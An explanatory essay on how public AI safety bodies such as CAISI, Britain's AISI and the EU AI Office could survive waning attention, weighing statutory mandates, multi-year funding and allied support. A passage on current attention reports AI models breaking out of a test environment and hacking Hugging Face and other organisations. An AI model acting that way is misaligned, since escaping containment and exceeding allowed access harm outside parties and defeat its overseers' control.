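# How AI safety bodies could be designed to survive when attention fades

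## What AI safety bodies are and what it means for one to survive

An AI safety body is a public institute, office or regulator that tests, studies or oversees advanced AI systems for serious risks. These risks include help with making a biological or chemical weapon, attacks on computer networks, and AI systems that escape their operators' control. The United States and Britain announced the first two bodies within a day of each other in November 2023, around the time of an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England. The European Union, Japan, South Korea and Canada followed over the next year or so.

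Most of these governments acted by ministerial or presidential decision, without waiting for a law, so the bodies were running within months. But this also left the bodies with little protection if the politicians who wanted them leave office or lose interest, and public interest in a danger often fades well before the danger does. The design question is which features would keep such a body in existence and doing its job once few people are paying attention.

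### The main bodies in December 2026

The American body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its official name has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since the autumn, after a presidential order directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". NIH's *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a notice to medical researchers, gives the terms. The center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency inside the Commerce Department, and it cannot compel a company to do anything. Its web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists tasks that include making voluntary agreements with developers, running unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security,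 and assessing foreign systems. The list also includes guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which is an unusual duty for a safety tester. The center is small, with a budget about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report.

That counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, run like a startup. It too depends on companies agreeing to let it test their models before release. But it does far more research of its own, and it says its team is the largest in any government working on AI capabilities and risks. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* repeats that claim with some supporting figures. In October 2026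 the British government promised AISI more money for testing and technical standards (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

The EU AI Office is a regulator, and the only one of the three whose requests have legal force. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) placed it inside an existing directorate-general, DG CONNECT, some months before the EU's AI Act became law. The Act then gave the Office its powers. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, run evaluations and request access to the most advanced models, and companies that do not comply can be fined up to 3% of global turnover (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The EU can also cut a firm off from its market, according to McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack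 down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests for information to 24 August. The responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told a member of the European Parliament that most of the Office's safety unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

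Japan's AI Safety Institute, which opened in February 2024 inside a government agency for information technology, mostly writes guidance on evaluation. South Korea's institute began work in November 2024 at a state electronics research institute, and the country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for it. Canada's also started in November 2024, with C$50 million over five years.

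| | CAISI (US) | AISI (UK) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding act | Commerce Department announcement, November 2023 | Prime minister's announcement, November 2023 | Commission Decision, January 2024 |
| Legal basis | Executive decision | Executive decision | Executive decision for the Office, AI Act for the powers |
| Host | NIST, Department of Commerce | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | European Commission, DG CONNECT |
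| Powers | Tests by voluntary agreement | Tests by voluntary agreement | Compulsory information and model access, fines, market restrictions |
| Latest budget | $10 million a year (ABC News) | £66 million a year (AI Security Institute), plus £120 million announced in October 2026 (HM Treasury) | No fixed sum in the founding decision; redeployed staff and Digital Europe Programme money (European Commission) |
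| Staff | "Tiny", with recent departures (ABC News) | About 250, some 90 of them technical, in August 2025 (Transformer) | More than 140, over 40 of them in the safety unit (Pisonero Hernández); 38 more announced in July 2026 (McNeil) |

### Mandates and money

CAISI and AISI have an executive mandate, which means they exist because of an order or decision by a president, minister or department, and a successor can withdraw it. For example, Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI safety in October 2023, and Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. The American institute survived only because the Commerce Department's new leadership chose to keep it.

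A statutory mandate is a duty, or a body's existence, set out in a law that the legislature has passed, and only another law can repeal it. The EU's powers over general-purpose AI models have this statutory basis. The AI Act defines the AI Office as a function of the Commission, so the duties belong to the Commission as a whole. A future Commission could reorganise the Office or merge it into something else, but it would still have to carry out those duties. The law itself can also change. The Commission proposed amendments to the Act in November 2025, with the stated aim of making the rules simpler and more innovation-friendly, and negotiators reached a political agreement on 7 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office* page.

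Legal existence does not guarantee funding. This is clearest in the US, where Congress authorizes a programme in one law and funds it in another. An authorization permits a programme and suggests a sum, but provides no money. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill that would write CAISI into law and authorize its funding. Passing that bill would not by itself give the centre more money.

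The money comes from an appropriation, normally made one year at a time. CAISI's is in the yearly bill that funds the Commerce Department, the Justice Department, NASA and several other agencies. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $81 billion in regular discretionary spending for the whole group. CAISI's $10 million is roughly one eight-thousandth of that. Because the sum is so small, keeping it costs Congress almost nothing, but few members would notice if it were cut.

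### The attention lull

An attention lull is a period in which the public, press and politicians lose interest in a risk that has not gone away. The American economist Anthony Downs gave the best-known account of how this happens in a 1972 essay on environmental politics, which described a five-stage "issue-attention cycle".

1. Before the public discovers the problem, it already exists and may even be at its worst, but only experts and interest groups care.
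2. Some dramatic event then produces alarm, and with the alarm a kind of euphoria. Politicians promise a solution, and people believe that society can solve the problem without rearranging itself very much.
3. The cost becomes clear. A real solution would take a great deal of money and would require sacrifices, some of them from groups that profit from things as they are.
4. Interest declines. Some people are discouraged, others feel threatened by the remedy or simply get bored, and by then another issue has usually entered its own second stage.
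5. The problem settles into a long twilight, with less attention than at the peak and occasional short revivals.

Downs argued that the cycle applies only where the problem hurts a minority, the arrangements that cause it benefit a majority or a powerful few, and the subject has lost its power to excite. AI fits the second condition well, since very many people use the systems and a few companies earn a lot from them. The third is more doubtful, because a steady run of dramatic incidents could hold attention for years. A disaster that hurt most people would also break the pattern. Downs was generalising from a handful of American issues of the 1960s and gave no durations, so the cycle is of little use for predicting when a lull will arrive.

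Downs wrote that the institutions governments create during the second stage almost always persist, and that they often continue to have some effect after the public has moved on. This implies that many survive without having any effect. Downs did not examine what separates these institutions from the ones that still have some.

Attention to AI is high now. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into another company, Hugging Face, as Stan reported, and within days Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked three organisations during testing. By November ABC News was describing growing public anxiety about out-of-control AI agents. Concern had already been rising before these incidents. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of American adults said the growing use of AI made them more concerned than excited, up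 from 37% in 2021. This looks like Downs's second stage, with some of the third as governments begin to weigh the drawbacks of regulation. A lull may be years off, but support for statutes and budgets is easiest to find before it starts, so anyone who wants a body to survive one has to design for it now.

The institutes had a small test in early 2025, when the political climate cooled. At a summit in Paris that February, the US vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. By June both the British and the American institutes had dropped "safety" from their names, but both carried on. The American one, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), survived the change of administration with "many of the same functions", said Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman behind the House bill, whom MeriTalk quoted in early 2026.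 MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, credited bipartisan support for the continuation of CAISI's core mission.

It was a mild test, however. It lasted months, and the Pew figures suggest that the public stayed worried while politicians' priorities shifted. A real lull would remove public and political support at once, perhaps for a decade.

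### Survival in name and in function

An AI safety body survives in name if it still exists, perhaps under a new title or in another department. To survive in function, it must also have the resources and freedom to do the work its founders gave it. Five checks help to tell the two apart: existence, budget, staff, access to models, and freedom to publish unwelcome findings.

Existence is the easiest to establish and says the least. CAISI passes, on its third name in three years.

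A safety body needs a budget that covers its task and that it can count on next year. AISI claims "long-term resourcing commitments" on top of its annual £66 million. The EU AI Office started from a weaker position than its legal powers would suggest, because its founding decision gave it no new money. The decision required DG CONNECT to find officials among its existing staff "in the light of budgetary constraints", and covered the other costs by shifting funds within the Digital Europe Programme.

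Staff numbers can mislead, since a body may fill its posts and still lack people who can test a frontier model. Sources also disagree on the numbers. Stan put the EU's enforcement unit at 36 people in July 2026, while Virkkunen put it at "over 40". The Office recruits contract staff for one year at first, with extensions up to six years in total, according to a July 2026 call from the European Commission (2026). One of Transformer's interviewees stressed how hard it is to find people with very narrow expertise who hold European citizenship and will move to Brussels. This check also applies to leadership. CAISI went through two directors in 2026. The Commerce Department hired and fired the first within days in April, and the second, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, as Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has been filling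 in since.

The difference in legal basis is clearest in access to models. CAISI can test systems from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release under new agreements announced in 2026. These build on earlier partnerships that the parties had renegotiated to match directives from the Commerce Secretary, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A company can let such an agreement lapse. Firms currently have reasons to cooperate, including public worry and the prospect of regulation, but both would weaken if attention faded. The EU's right of access would remain in law, though it is unclear whether some 40 people could use it well against several of the richest companies in the world.

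The last check, freedom to publish unwelcome findings, is the hardest to observe from outside, because an unpublished report leaves little trace. ABC News reported in November 2026 that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, that Congress had been asking why since August, and that two anonymous former officials said a White House office now wanted CAISI's staff to report there informally. The evidence is incomplete. The White House did not answer specific questions, and some people argue that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and possibly more money. Two weeks later CAISI did release draft guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "uplift" means the extra help an AI system gives someone with a task. But guidance on method does not embarrass any company, so it does not show whether the centre can publish unwelcome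 findings. A critical report on a leading American model would settle the matter, but the two assessments the centre published earlier in the year, on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, were both of Chinese models.

These troubles came at a time of intense public interest, so fading attention is not the only thing that can weaken a safety body.

Pressure on findings may come from politicians, as critics fear in CAISI's case, or from companies. When companies succeed, the result is regulatory capture, in which an industry steers the body that oversees it towards the industry's interest and away from the public's. An old example is the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887 to restrain the American railways and which lasted until 1995. In 1892 Richard Olney, a railway lawyer who soon afterwards became attorney general, advised a railway president not to try to abolish it.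 He reasoned that the commission satisfied the popular demand for supervision while supervising almost nothing. Historians disagree about how fair his description was.

Five design features come up repeatedly as ways to make a public body last. A mandate in statute means opponents have to win a vote in the legislature to close the body. Funding fixed for several years spares it an annual fight over its budget. Industry fees move its costs from the public budget to the companies it oversees. A national security mission gives it allies in the defence and intelligence services, whose interest in a threat depends less on news coverage. Services that companies rely on, such as test results their customers ask to see, give the industry a reason to defend the body, though perhaps also leverage over it.

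## The case for protecting the body through law and guaranteed money

People who favour a statutory mandate and multi-year funding see a period of alarm about AI as a short chance to pass laws and commit money that legislators would refuse in a quiet year. They think supporters waste that chance if they use it for announcements, summits and voluntary agreements, because none of these binds a later government.

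### Why a winning coalition ties its successors' hands

Terry Moe, a political scientist at Stanford University, set out the theory behind this view in a 1989 chapter, "The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure". Moe began with an interest group that has just gained enough power to create an agency. The group does not own the agency, and whoever holds office next will have the same legal right to redirect it, cut its funding or close it. Moe called this political uncertainty. He argued that a group that expects to lose power will design its agency with its opponents in mind.

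Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of graduate students' notes on the chapter, lists the methods available to such a group. The group can write detailed rules into the law, which leaves later politicians less to decide. It can staff the agency with professionals, who tend to defend their own autonomy, and limit the number of political appointees. It can also oppose provisions for political oversight, place the agency somewhere safe within the government, and give the courts a larger role in the agency's decisions.

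Detailed rules slow an agency down, and protecting it from opponents also makes it harder for its founders to redirect. Moe thought that groups accept designs they would never choose on technical grounds. These drawbacks could be especially serious with AI, since a 2023 law that prescribed particular tests would have been of little use for the models of 2026.

Opponents could still repeal the law, but Moe replied that American lawmaking has many veto points, stages at which somebody can stop a bill. In *Power and Political Institutions* (2005), he explained that founders may need a strong coalition to create an agency, but a weaker coalition, or even a few legislators who come to its aid when needed, can protect it. He wrote that the agency "can live forever as long as no new legislation is passed".

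Moe was writing about hostile successors. In an attention lull, most successors would be indifferent. They wouldn't bother to repeal the law, so the mandate would stand. But the yearly appropriation needs a new vote, and the budget of a body with few supporters may shrink without anyone having decided to harm it. This is why the case for a statute usually comes with a case for multi-year money.

Matthew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast gave reasons to doubt that a coalition can keep the law simple and correct the agency later if it strays. In 1987 they argued that well-chosen procedures can keep an agency close to its founders' wishes even when the founders have stopped watching, as they would in a lull. They extended the argument in 1989, in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy*, with a hypothetical case in which a House, a Senate and a president want different policies and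 settle on a compromise. The agency then drifts towards the policy the president originally wanted. Congress cannot restore the compromise by ordinary legislation, because the president prefers the agency's new position and will veto the bill. Even if the agency drifts so far that all three want to act, they bargain from a new starting point and will probably reach a different deal.

The example leaves out veto overrides and assumes a single round of play, but it describes a real danger for a body like CAISI. If its leaders shifted its work from testing models to promoting American companies, Congress might be unable to agree on shifting it back, even if no member had changed their mind.

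### When protection is worth its price

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose a coalition governs today and its opponents will govern next term with probability *p*. While the coalition governs, it values an unprotected agency at 100 a term. If its opponents win the next election, they close the unprotected agency, and its value falls to 0. If the coalition protects the agency by law, the agency survives whoever governs, but the extra rules reduce its value to 80 a term.

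- Unprotected agency: 100 + (1 − *p*) × 100 = 200 − 100*p*
- Protected agency: 80 + 80 = 160

Protection is worthwhile when 160 is more than 200 − 100*p*, or when *p* is above 0.4. At even odds, the protected agency is worth 160 and the unprotected one 150. If opponents have only a 30% chance, the unprotected agency is worth 170, so the coalition should leave it unprotected.

If the chance of losing, *p*, is the same in every later term, protection over *n* terms is worthwhile when *p* is greater than (1 − *a*) × *n*/(*n* − 1), where *a* is the share of its value that the agency keeps when protected. This threshold falls as the number of terms grows.

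| Value the protected agency keeps | Protection pays over two terms if | Protection pays over five terms if |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | *p* is above 0.20 | *p* is above 0.125 |
| 80% | *p* is above 0.40 | *p* is above 0.25 |
| 50% | Never | *p* is above 0.625 |

So a supporter who expects AI risks to last through several governments can rationally accept quite a weak body if it lasts.

The numbers are invented, but the set-up simplifies a model by Rui de Figueiredo, a political scientist at Berkeley, who published the work as an article in 2002. The working-paper version, *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation* (de Figueiredo, 2001), corrects an important assumption of Moe's, that all groups face the same uncertainty. De Figueiredo let the odds of winning vary between groups and found that groups that seldom win are the most likely to insulate their agencies.

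Evenly matched parties can restrain each other because each will hold power again soon and can then punish the other for wrecking its programmes. Suppose the next term counts for 90% as much as the present one. De Figueiredo's formula then implies that two parties with equal chances of winning can leave each other's programmes in place if sharing gives each at least 55% of what it would get by ruling alone. A party that expects to win four elections in five has less to fear from retaliation, so it needs at least 82%.

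De Figueiredo illustrated this with two historical examples, though he did not offer them as tests. In 1927 American broadcasters wanted a radio regulator and had almost no organised opponents. Congress gave the new Federal Radio Commission wide discretion and little protection against future appointees. By contrast, Democrats seeking lower tariffs controlled both houses in only five of the thirty Congresses between 1871 and 1931, and Republicans repeatedly reversed their tariff cuts. When Democrats got another chance in 1934, they moved authority over tariffs from Congress to the president, hoping to make lower tariffs last.

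Supporters of AI safety bodies look more like the Democrats of 1934 than the broadcasters of 1927. Their influence peaks when the public is alarmed, while AI companies have money and lobbyists every year. Here *p* is the probability that some future government, of either party, will have no use for the body, but it is hard to estimate. It is not simply the chance that the other party wins, since the American institute survived the change from Biden to Trump.

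The example also assumes that the law stays in force. If a hostile government repealed it half the time, the threshold in the two-term case would rise from 0.4 to about 0.67. If repeal were certain, protection would never be worthwhile, since the coalition would accept its drawbacks and get nothing in return. Moe and Michael Caldwell argued in 1994 that parliamentary systems come close to this second case, because a government with a majority can usually pass whatever law it likes. A statute therefore protects a body less in Britain than in the United States. De Figueiredo's result suggests that a British body would get more protection from two parties that both expect to govern again and want to keep it.

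### The advocates' reasons

Jay Obernolte, whose House bill would codify CAISI, has made this case the longest. He sponsored an earlier attempt in 2024. *Rep. Obernolte plans to reintroduce bill codifying AI Safety Institute at NIST* (Baksh, 2025) reported that he announced another in February 2025, amid worry about the institute's fate after Trump revoked Biden's AI order. A year later, he gave an explanation close to Moe's theory. He told a hearing covered by MeriTalk that it was "unhealthy" for every new administration to "spin up a brand-new agency", and that the government needed one with a "long-term mission".

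Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, agreed at the same hearing that Congress should codify the center. But he wanted it to focus on technical standards, while Obernolte had just called its model evaluations essential.

By July 2026 their positions were closer. Kratsios told Obernolte at a hearing that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources" and said it needed to recruit experts for testing and evaluation, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face the day before, and Obernolte cited the attack as proof that the center's work was urgent. He said the center needed nearly $100 million a year, compared with the $10 million it had received in each of the last three fiscal years. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the committee, had already said she would support that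 figure.

The campaign for money has had broad support outside Congress, but it has focused on the short term. In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other groups, universities and companies wrote to the House appropriators, asking Congress to increase funding for NIST and CAISI "in the upcoming fiscal year". Obernolte's bill would authorize money up to 2032, but Congress would still have to appropriate it. American advocates therefore have a developed plan for protecting the body through law, but a much less developed one for guaranteeing its money.

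Supporters of a similar Senate bill, from the Republican Todd Young and the Democrat Maria Cantwell, mostly talk about American leadership in the statements collected in *Future of AI Innovation* (2026), from Senator Young's office. Austin Carson of SeedAI, a non-profit, wrote that the foundation of that leadership is "institutional, not just industrial", and that the benefits of the new institutions would "compound over decades". The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade body, complained that Britain's institute was far better resourced. Only the Alliance for Secure AI gave priority to trust in the models. Arguments about leadership may hold up better than arguments about danger when attention fades, because they don't depend on a recent incident. But a coalition built on competitiveness may not defend a safety tester whose findings embarrass an American company.

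In Britain the argument is more about powers than survival. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described AISI as treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew. A month later the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members, listed ten gaps in the country's AI safeguards in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The lack of statutory powers for access to models came second, after the failure to define harms and acceptable risks. Such powers would matter most when attention fades. A later majority could still repeal them, so the committee's cross-party membership may matter as much to their durability as the law itself.

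### Weakness written into the law

The strongest argument against relying on a statute comes from Moe himself. Founders rarely win outright because they need votes from people who dislike the agency, who ask for changes to its design in return. According to Wikisum, Moe thought opponents would want procedures that let them appeal and delay, appointments that politicians control, and "objective" assessments of what each decision would do. He described opposition groups as "dedicated to crippling the bureaucracy". Presidents then add controls of their own.

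Moe's example was the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American regulator of workplace safety. Labour unions feared that later governments would neglect the agency, so they added clumsy provisions to the law to force it to act. Business could not stop the law but obtained a fragmented structure, including a separate research institute. De Figueiredo summarised Moe as arguing that such concessions, written into the agency's own statute, "ultimately crippled OSHA".

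In the worked example, each concession lowers the value that the protected agency keeps. If the agency keeps 80% of its value, the law is a good bargain even when opponents have only even odds of winning each election. If it keeps 50%, the law is a bad bargain over two terms, and over five terms it is worthwhile only if opponents are likely to win most elections.

Some of this is visible in the American proposals. A draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would let the Commerce secretary appoint CAISI's director, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Moe had this kind of political control in mind, and the department has already used it to dismiss one director. The drawbacks can also extend beyond the agency, since the same draft would block many state AI laws for three years. A supporter of AI safety could reasonably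 decide that a permanent CAISI does not justify blocking those laws.

The usual reply is that Congress can amend a weak statute, but without one, supporters would have to build a coalition from nothing, perhaps in a year when the issue gets little attention. The House science committee followed a version of this reasoning in June. Obernolte called his own bill's $20 million a year "insufficient" and offered, then withdrew, an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He also offered and withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on the number of technical experts, Roll Call reported. The chairman, Brian Babin, wanted to authorize the center in a way "that does not undermine future progress on the bill" and promised to settle the amount later. The committee then approved the bill unanimously.

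The reply is partly right, but it fits poorly with the theory used to justify the statute. An amendment has to pass the same veto points as a repeal, so the obstacles that protect a good mandate also protect a bad clause. Moe thought that choices made when an agency is created usually last longer and matter more than later ones. Amendments also don't always help the agency. McCubbins and colleagues recount that Congress gave the Environmental Protection Agency simple procedures for air pollution rules in 1970, then replaced them with more demanding ones in 1977.

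If supporters have to give something up to get the agency's statute passed, they should accept a low authorized sum before they accept limits on its powers. A low sum is fairly easy to fix, because appropriators return to the budget every year and can raise it without reopening the agency's design. Fixing a cap on experts, a director whom a minister can dismiss at will, or a missing right of access to models would need a new law, and few legislators would spend time on one when attention has faded.

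## The case for making the body useful to powerful allies

A law can keep a body in existence, but legislators still have to vote regularly on its budget, and ministers still have to choose its director and decide whether to take its advice. Supporters of the second view argue that laws and budgets last only while somebody defends them, so a body survives by being needed by security agencies, companies or other parts of government. Such allies are especially valuable when public attention fades, because they would lose something specific if the body closed and so keep paying attention to it.

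### How an agency earns its freedom

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter gives the fullest theory behind this view in *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), which compares three American departments between the Civil War and the late 1920s. He asked why the Post Office and the Department of Agriculture could make national policy, sometimes against the wishes of very powerful politicians, while the Department of the Interior could not.

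Carpenter called an agency autonomous when politicians let its officials do what they think best, even though the politicians would have preferred something else. He thought this freedom came less from legal powers than from leverage. To gain that leverage, an agency first earns a reputation for doing something useful that nobody else can do. Its officials then build ties with many different groups that value the work, until politicians find that overruling the agency would hurt them politically.

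Of his cases, the closest to a modern AI safety body is the Bureau of Chemistry, a scientific office in the Department of Agriculture. Its chief, Harvey Wiley, campaigned for twenty years for a national law against adulterated food and drugs. Congress voted his bill down in the late 1890s and again in the early 1900s.

Wiley started by building a reputation. His chemists tested what was in American food, and from 1902 they fed preservatives to young volunteers, whom newspapers called the Poison Squad. Wiley sent his results to Congress and lectured around the country, and by 1905 he was a household name.

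He also built a coalition of more than a hundred organisations, including women's clubs, the American Medical Association, farmers, temperance campaigners, state officials and the National Board of Trade. These groups agreed on little else, so no party or industry could claim the coalition or easily buy it off.

The bureau then gained this freedom in 1906, when the Pure Food and Drugs Act passed despite the Speaker of the House's long opposition. Wiley and his colleagues had written much of the act. After that, Carpenter wrote, members of the coalition defended the bureau whenever opponents tried to restrict its work. The bureau later became the Food and Drug Administration.

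The Interior Department looked stronger on paper. It controlled vast public lands, paid pensions to Civil War veterans in every state, and from 1902 had more than $100 million to spend on irrigating the West. Yet Carpenter judged it perhaps the weakest agency in American government before the New Deal. On pensions it did what congressional Republicans and the main veterans' organisation wanted, and in 1905 it lost the national forests to the Agriculture Department. This counts against relying on formal powers alone. It also suggests that one strong ally can be worse than none if that ally ends up controlling the agency.

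Carpenter chose departments that nobody abolished or merged during the period, so his comparison cannot show that useful agencies outlive useless ones. The Interior Department survived too. He explains survival in function rather than formal survival. He also left out the military and the State Department, because the president has more authority over foreign policy, so we can learn little from his theory about bodies whose main allies are security agencies. The political scientist Samuel Kernell disputed his account of the officials' role, giving Congress more of the credit for changes at the Post Office, and Carpenter published a reply in 2001. If Kernell was right, an agency may do well mainly when legislators already want what it offers.

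The theory also depends on time and stable staff. Legal Planet's *Is Bureaucratic Leadership an Oxymoron?* (2012), which draws lessons for environmental agencies, notes that most of the innovators were bureau chiefs in the middle of the hierarchy. They could spend years getting to know their supporters, whereas CAISI lost two directors in 2026 alone.

### Why people defend what they have invested in

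*Reforms at Risk*, a 2008 book by Eric Patashnik, a political scientist at Brown University, is about what happens to reforms after they become law. Summarising the book in an interview with the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, he said a reform lasts when companies or consumers make investments that depend on it and are hard to reverse. He said it also helps if the reform weakens or divides the groups that opposed it.

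Airline deregulation weakened old interest groups and created new ones. After Congress removed federal control of fares and routes in 1978, some of the carriers that had benefited most from the old rules went bankrupt. New airlines appeared and companies invested in new route networks (Kelman, 2008, *How to sustain reforms*). Restoring the old system would have made those investments much less valuable. Patashnik was less sure about the reforms of the 1990s that made government purchasing more flexible. Those reforms won over career staff and some new technology suppliers, but the old interest groups remained.

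Patashnik put more weight on interest groups than on opinion polls taken when a law passes. Groups notice small changes in rules and budgets that most voters never hear about, so their support could outlast a wave of public alarm. But that support takes time to build. Patashnik cited research by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, which found that in each of its first ten years a federal programme has a 4–5% chance of being changed or abolished, and a 1% chance of being abolished. Over the decade, between a third and two-fifths of programmes are changed or abolished, and about a tenth are abolished. CAISI and AISI are three years old, so they are still in their first decade.

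Safety testing produces few investments that depend on the testing body's survival. A company that gives the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) a model before release can stop doing so next time and lose little. Inspect, AISI's software for running evaluations, has users in several countries, but it is open source, so they could keep using it if AISI closed. They would lose AISI's maintenance, which gives them less reason to lobby for the institute than losing the software would.

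The benefits are also hard to see. Patashnik gave the example of public health rules that slightly reduce the spread of disease. Such rules may do a great deal of good, but few people know they have benefited, so it is hard to build a broad coalition around them. Similarly, when a tester finds a flaw in time to prevent an attack, few of the people it would have harmed know about it. For programmes whose beneficiaries are scattered or politically weak, Patashnik recommended making the law as permanent as possible, and aiming for at least a decade. His argument for allies therefore also supports a statute where allies are hardest to find.

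### Who wants a useful, voluntary body

American officials have presented CAISI as a service to companies since renaming it in June 2025. The Commerce Department said the center would be "industry's primary point of contact" in government for testing and joint research, as MacKenzie reported.

Companies had for some time been asking the government to keep the institute. In October 2024 the Information Technology Industry Council (2024), a trade association, wrote to Congress with Amazon, Anthropic, Cisco and others to ask for a law before the end of the year that would give "much needed certainty" to the institute's role. Congress did not pass one. In March 2025 eight organisations, most of them trade associations or technology policy groups, wrote to the new Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. They warned in their letter, i2Coalition's *Advancing American AI Leadership* (2025), that cuts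 at NIST would damage the American AI industry's ability to lead. They also praised the agency's "light-touch, non-regulatory approach" and accepted a shift towards security.

Three months later Lutnick kept the institute but renamed it and put more emphasis on security. The letter may have helped, though the administration had its own reasons for wanting a testing centre.

The best reason for keeping such a body voluntary is that companies then have little reason to organise against it. Patashnik warned that policies run into trouble when they impose large losses on a few organised groups, and a body that cannot compel anyone imposes few losses. Companies may even lobby for its budget. The Software & Information Industry Association and the software company Workday signed the April 2026 letter for more CAISI money, alongside safety groups and universities. None of the leading AI developers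 signed it, although Anthropic had signed the letter for the previous fiscal year, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) also published. Not signing is weak evidence that a developer doesn't support the center, and OpenAI had separately asked policymakers for more money and support for it by August, according to ABC News.

British ministers have defended a voluntary body on different grounds. When a member of the House of Lords asked whether AISI would get binding powers, Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, answered for the government that the institute researches serious risks and that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems where people use them.

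The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it is useful to both companies and ministers. Companies give it models before release and let it see how they develop them, and in return it says it can support their decisions about safety. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute's tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities. Ministers get technical advice they could not easily find elsewhere. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and its staff include people from the labs and the intelligence services.

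This advice had a visible effect in November 2026. AISI's directors warned Prime Minister Andy Burnham that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (listed on the institute's website as de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The next day, Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs and proposed that independent experts check how developers manage risks. Byrne (2026) published the exchange in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Burnham, who leads a Labour government, called the institute "a global asset" and credited his Conservative predecessor Rishi Sunak with founding it.

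Support from both main parties matters a lot to a body with no statutory basis. But Burnham spoke at a time of intense alarm, the passages he read named no company, and he said people in the labs had told him that intervention was needed. So his praise does not show what would happen if the institute criticised a model that a company or the government badly wanted to release.

### Findings that hurt an ally

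Allies defend the services they use, but they may not defend a finding that costs them money or embarrasses them. A safety body sometimes has to produce such findings.

| Ally | What it gets | What it gives | Findings it may not defend |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Extra testing, advice on safeguards | Models, technical information | A flagship model is too dangerous to release |
| Security agencies | Early warning of new threats | Expertise, political weight | A system they rely on is unsafe |
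| Ministers | Expert advice | Money, a mandate | Their own AI policy adds to the risk |
| Software companies and trade associations | Standards, testing methods | Lobbying for the budget | Products already on sale need costly changes |

Wiley's career shows that a broad coalition can save a bureau without being able to protect all its findings. Theodore Roosevelt signed the 1906 act, but two years later, after complaints from food manufacturers, he appointed a board of outside scientists to review Wiley's conclusions. The board disagreed with him about sodium benzoate, a common preservative, and the government allowed its use. The review was not simply a favour to industry, since some scientists thought Wiley had gone beyond his evidence. He resigned in 1912.

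AISI learned in September 2026 that it can lose access to models without any dispute over its findings. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until the US government had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). An American official said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure first. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute.

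The administration dropped the request in October, according to a newspaper report described in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Access had been interrupted for 17 days. A supporter of the second view could point out that access returned without a law, but AISI had no way to insist on it. British legislation might not have settled the matter either, since the companies, their models and the government making the request were all American.

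### Whether unlike allies solve the problem

But under Carpenter's theory, a body with several different kinds of allies can risk offending one at a time, because it does not depend on any one of them. If each ally has a 40% chance of deserting the body after an unwelcome finding, a body with one ally has a 40% chance of being left without a defender. With three allies who decide independently, the chance falls to 6.4%.

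The allies need to be unlike one another because similar allies may desert together. Three AI companies might all desert over the same finding, since a strict judgement on one company's model could delay the others' models too. If they always moved together, the risk would still be 40%, the same as with one ally. The lower risk with three independent allies also depends on one loyal ally being enough to win a budget fight. If the body needs at least two, it loses about 35% of the time, which is not much better than having one ally.

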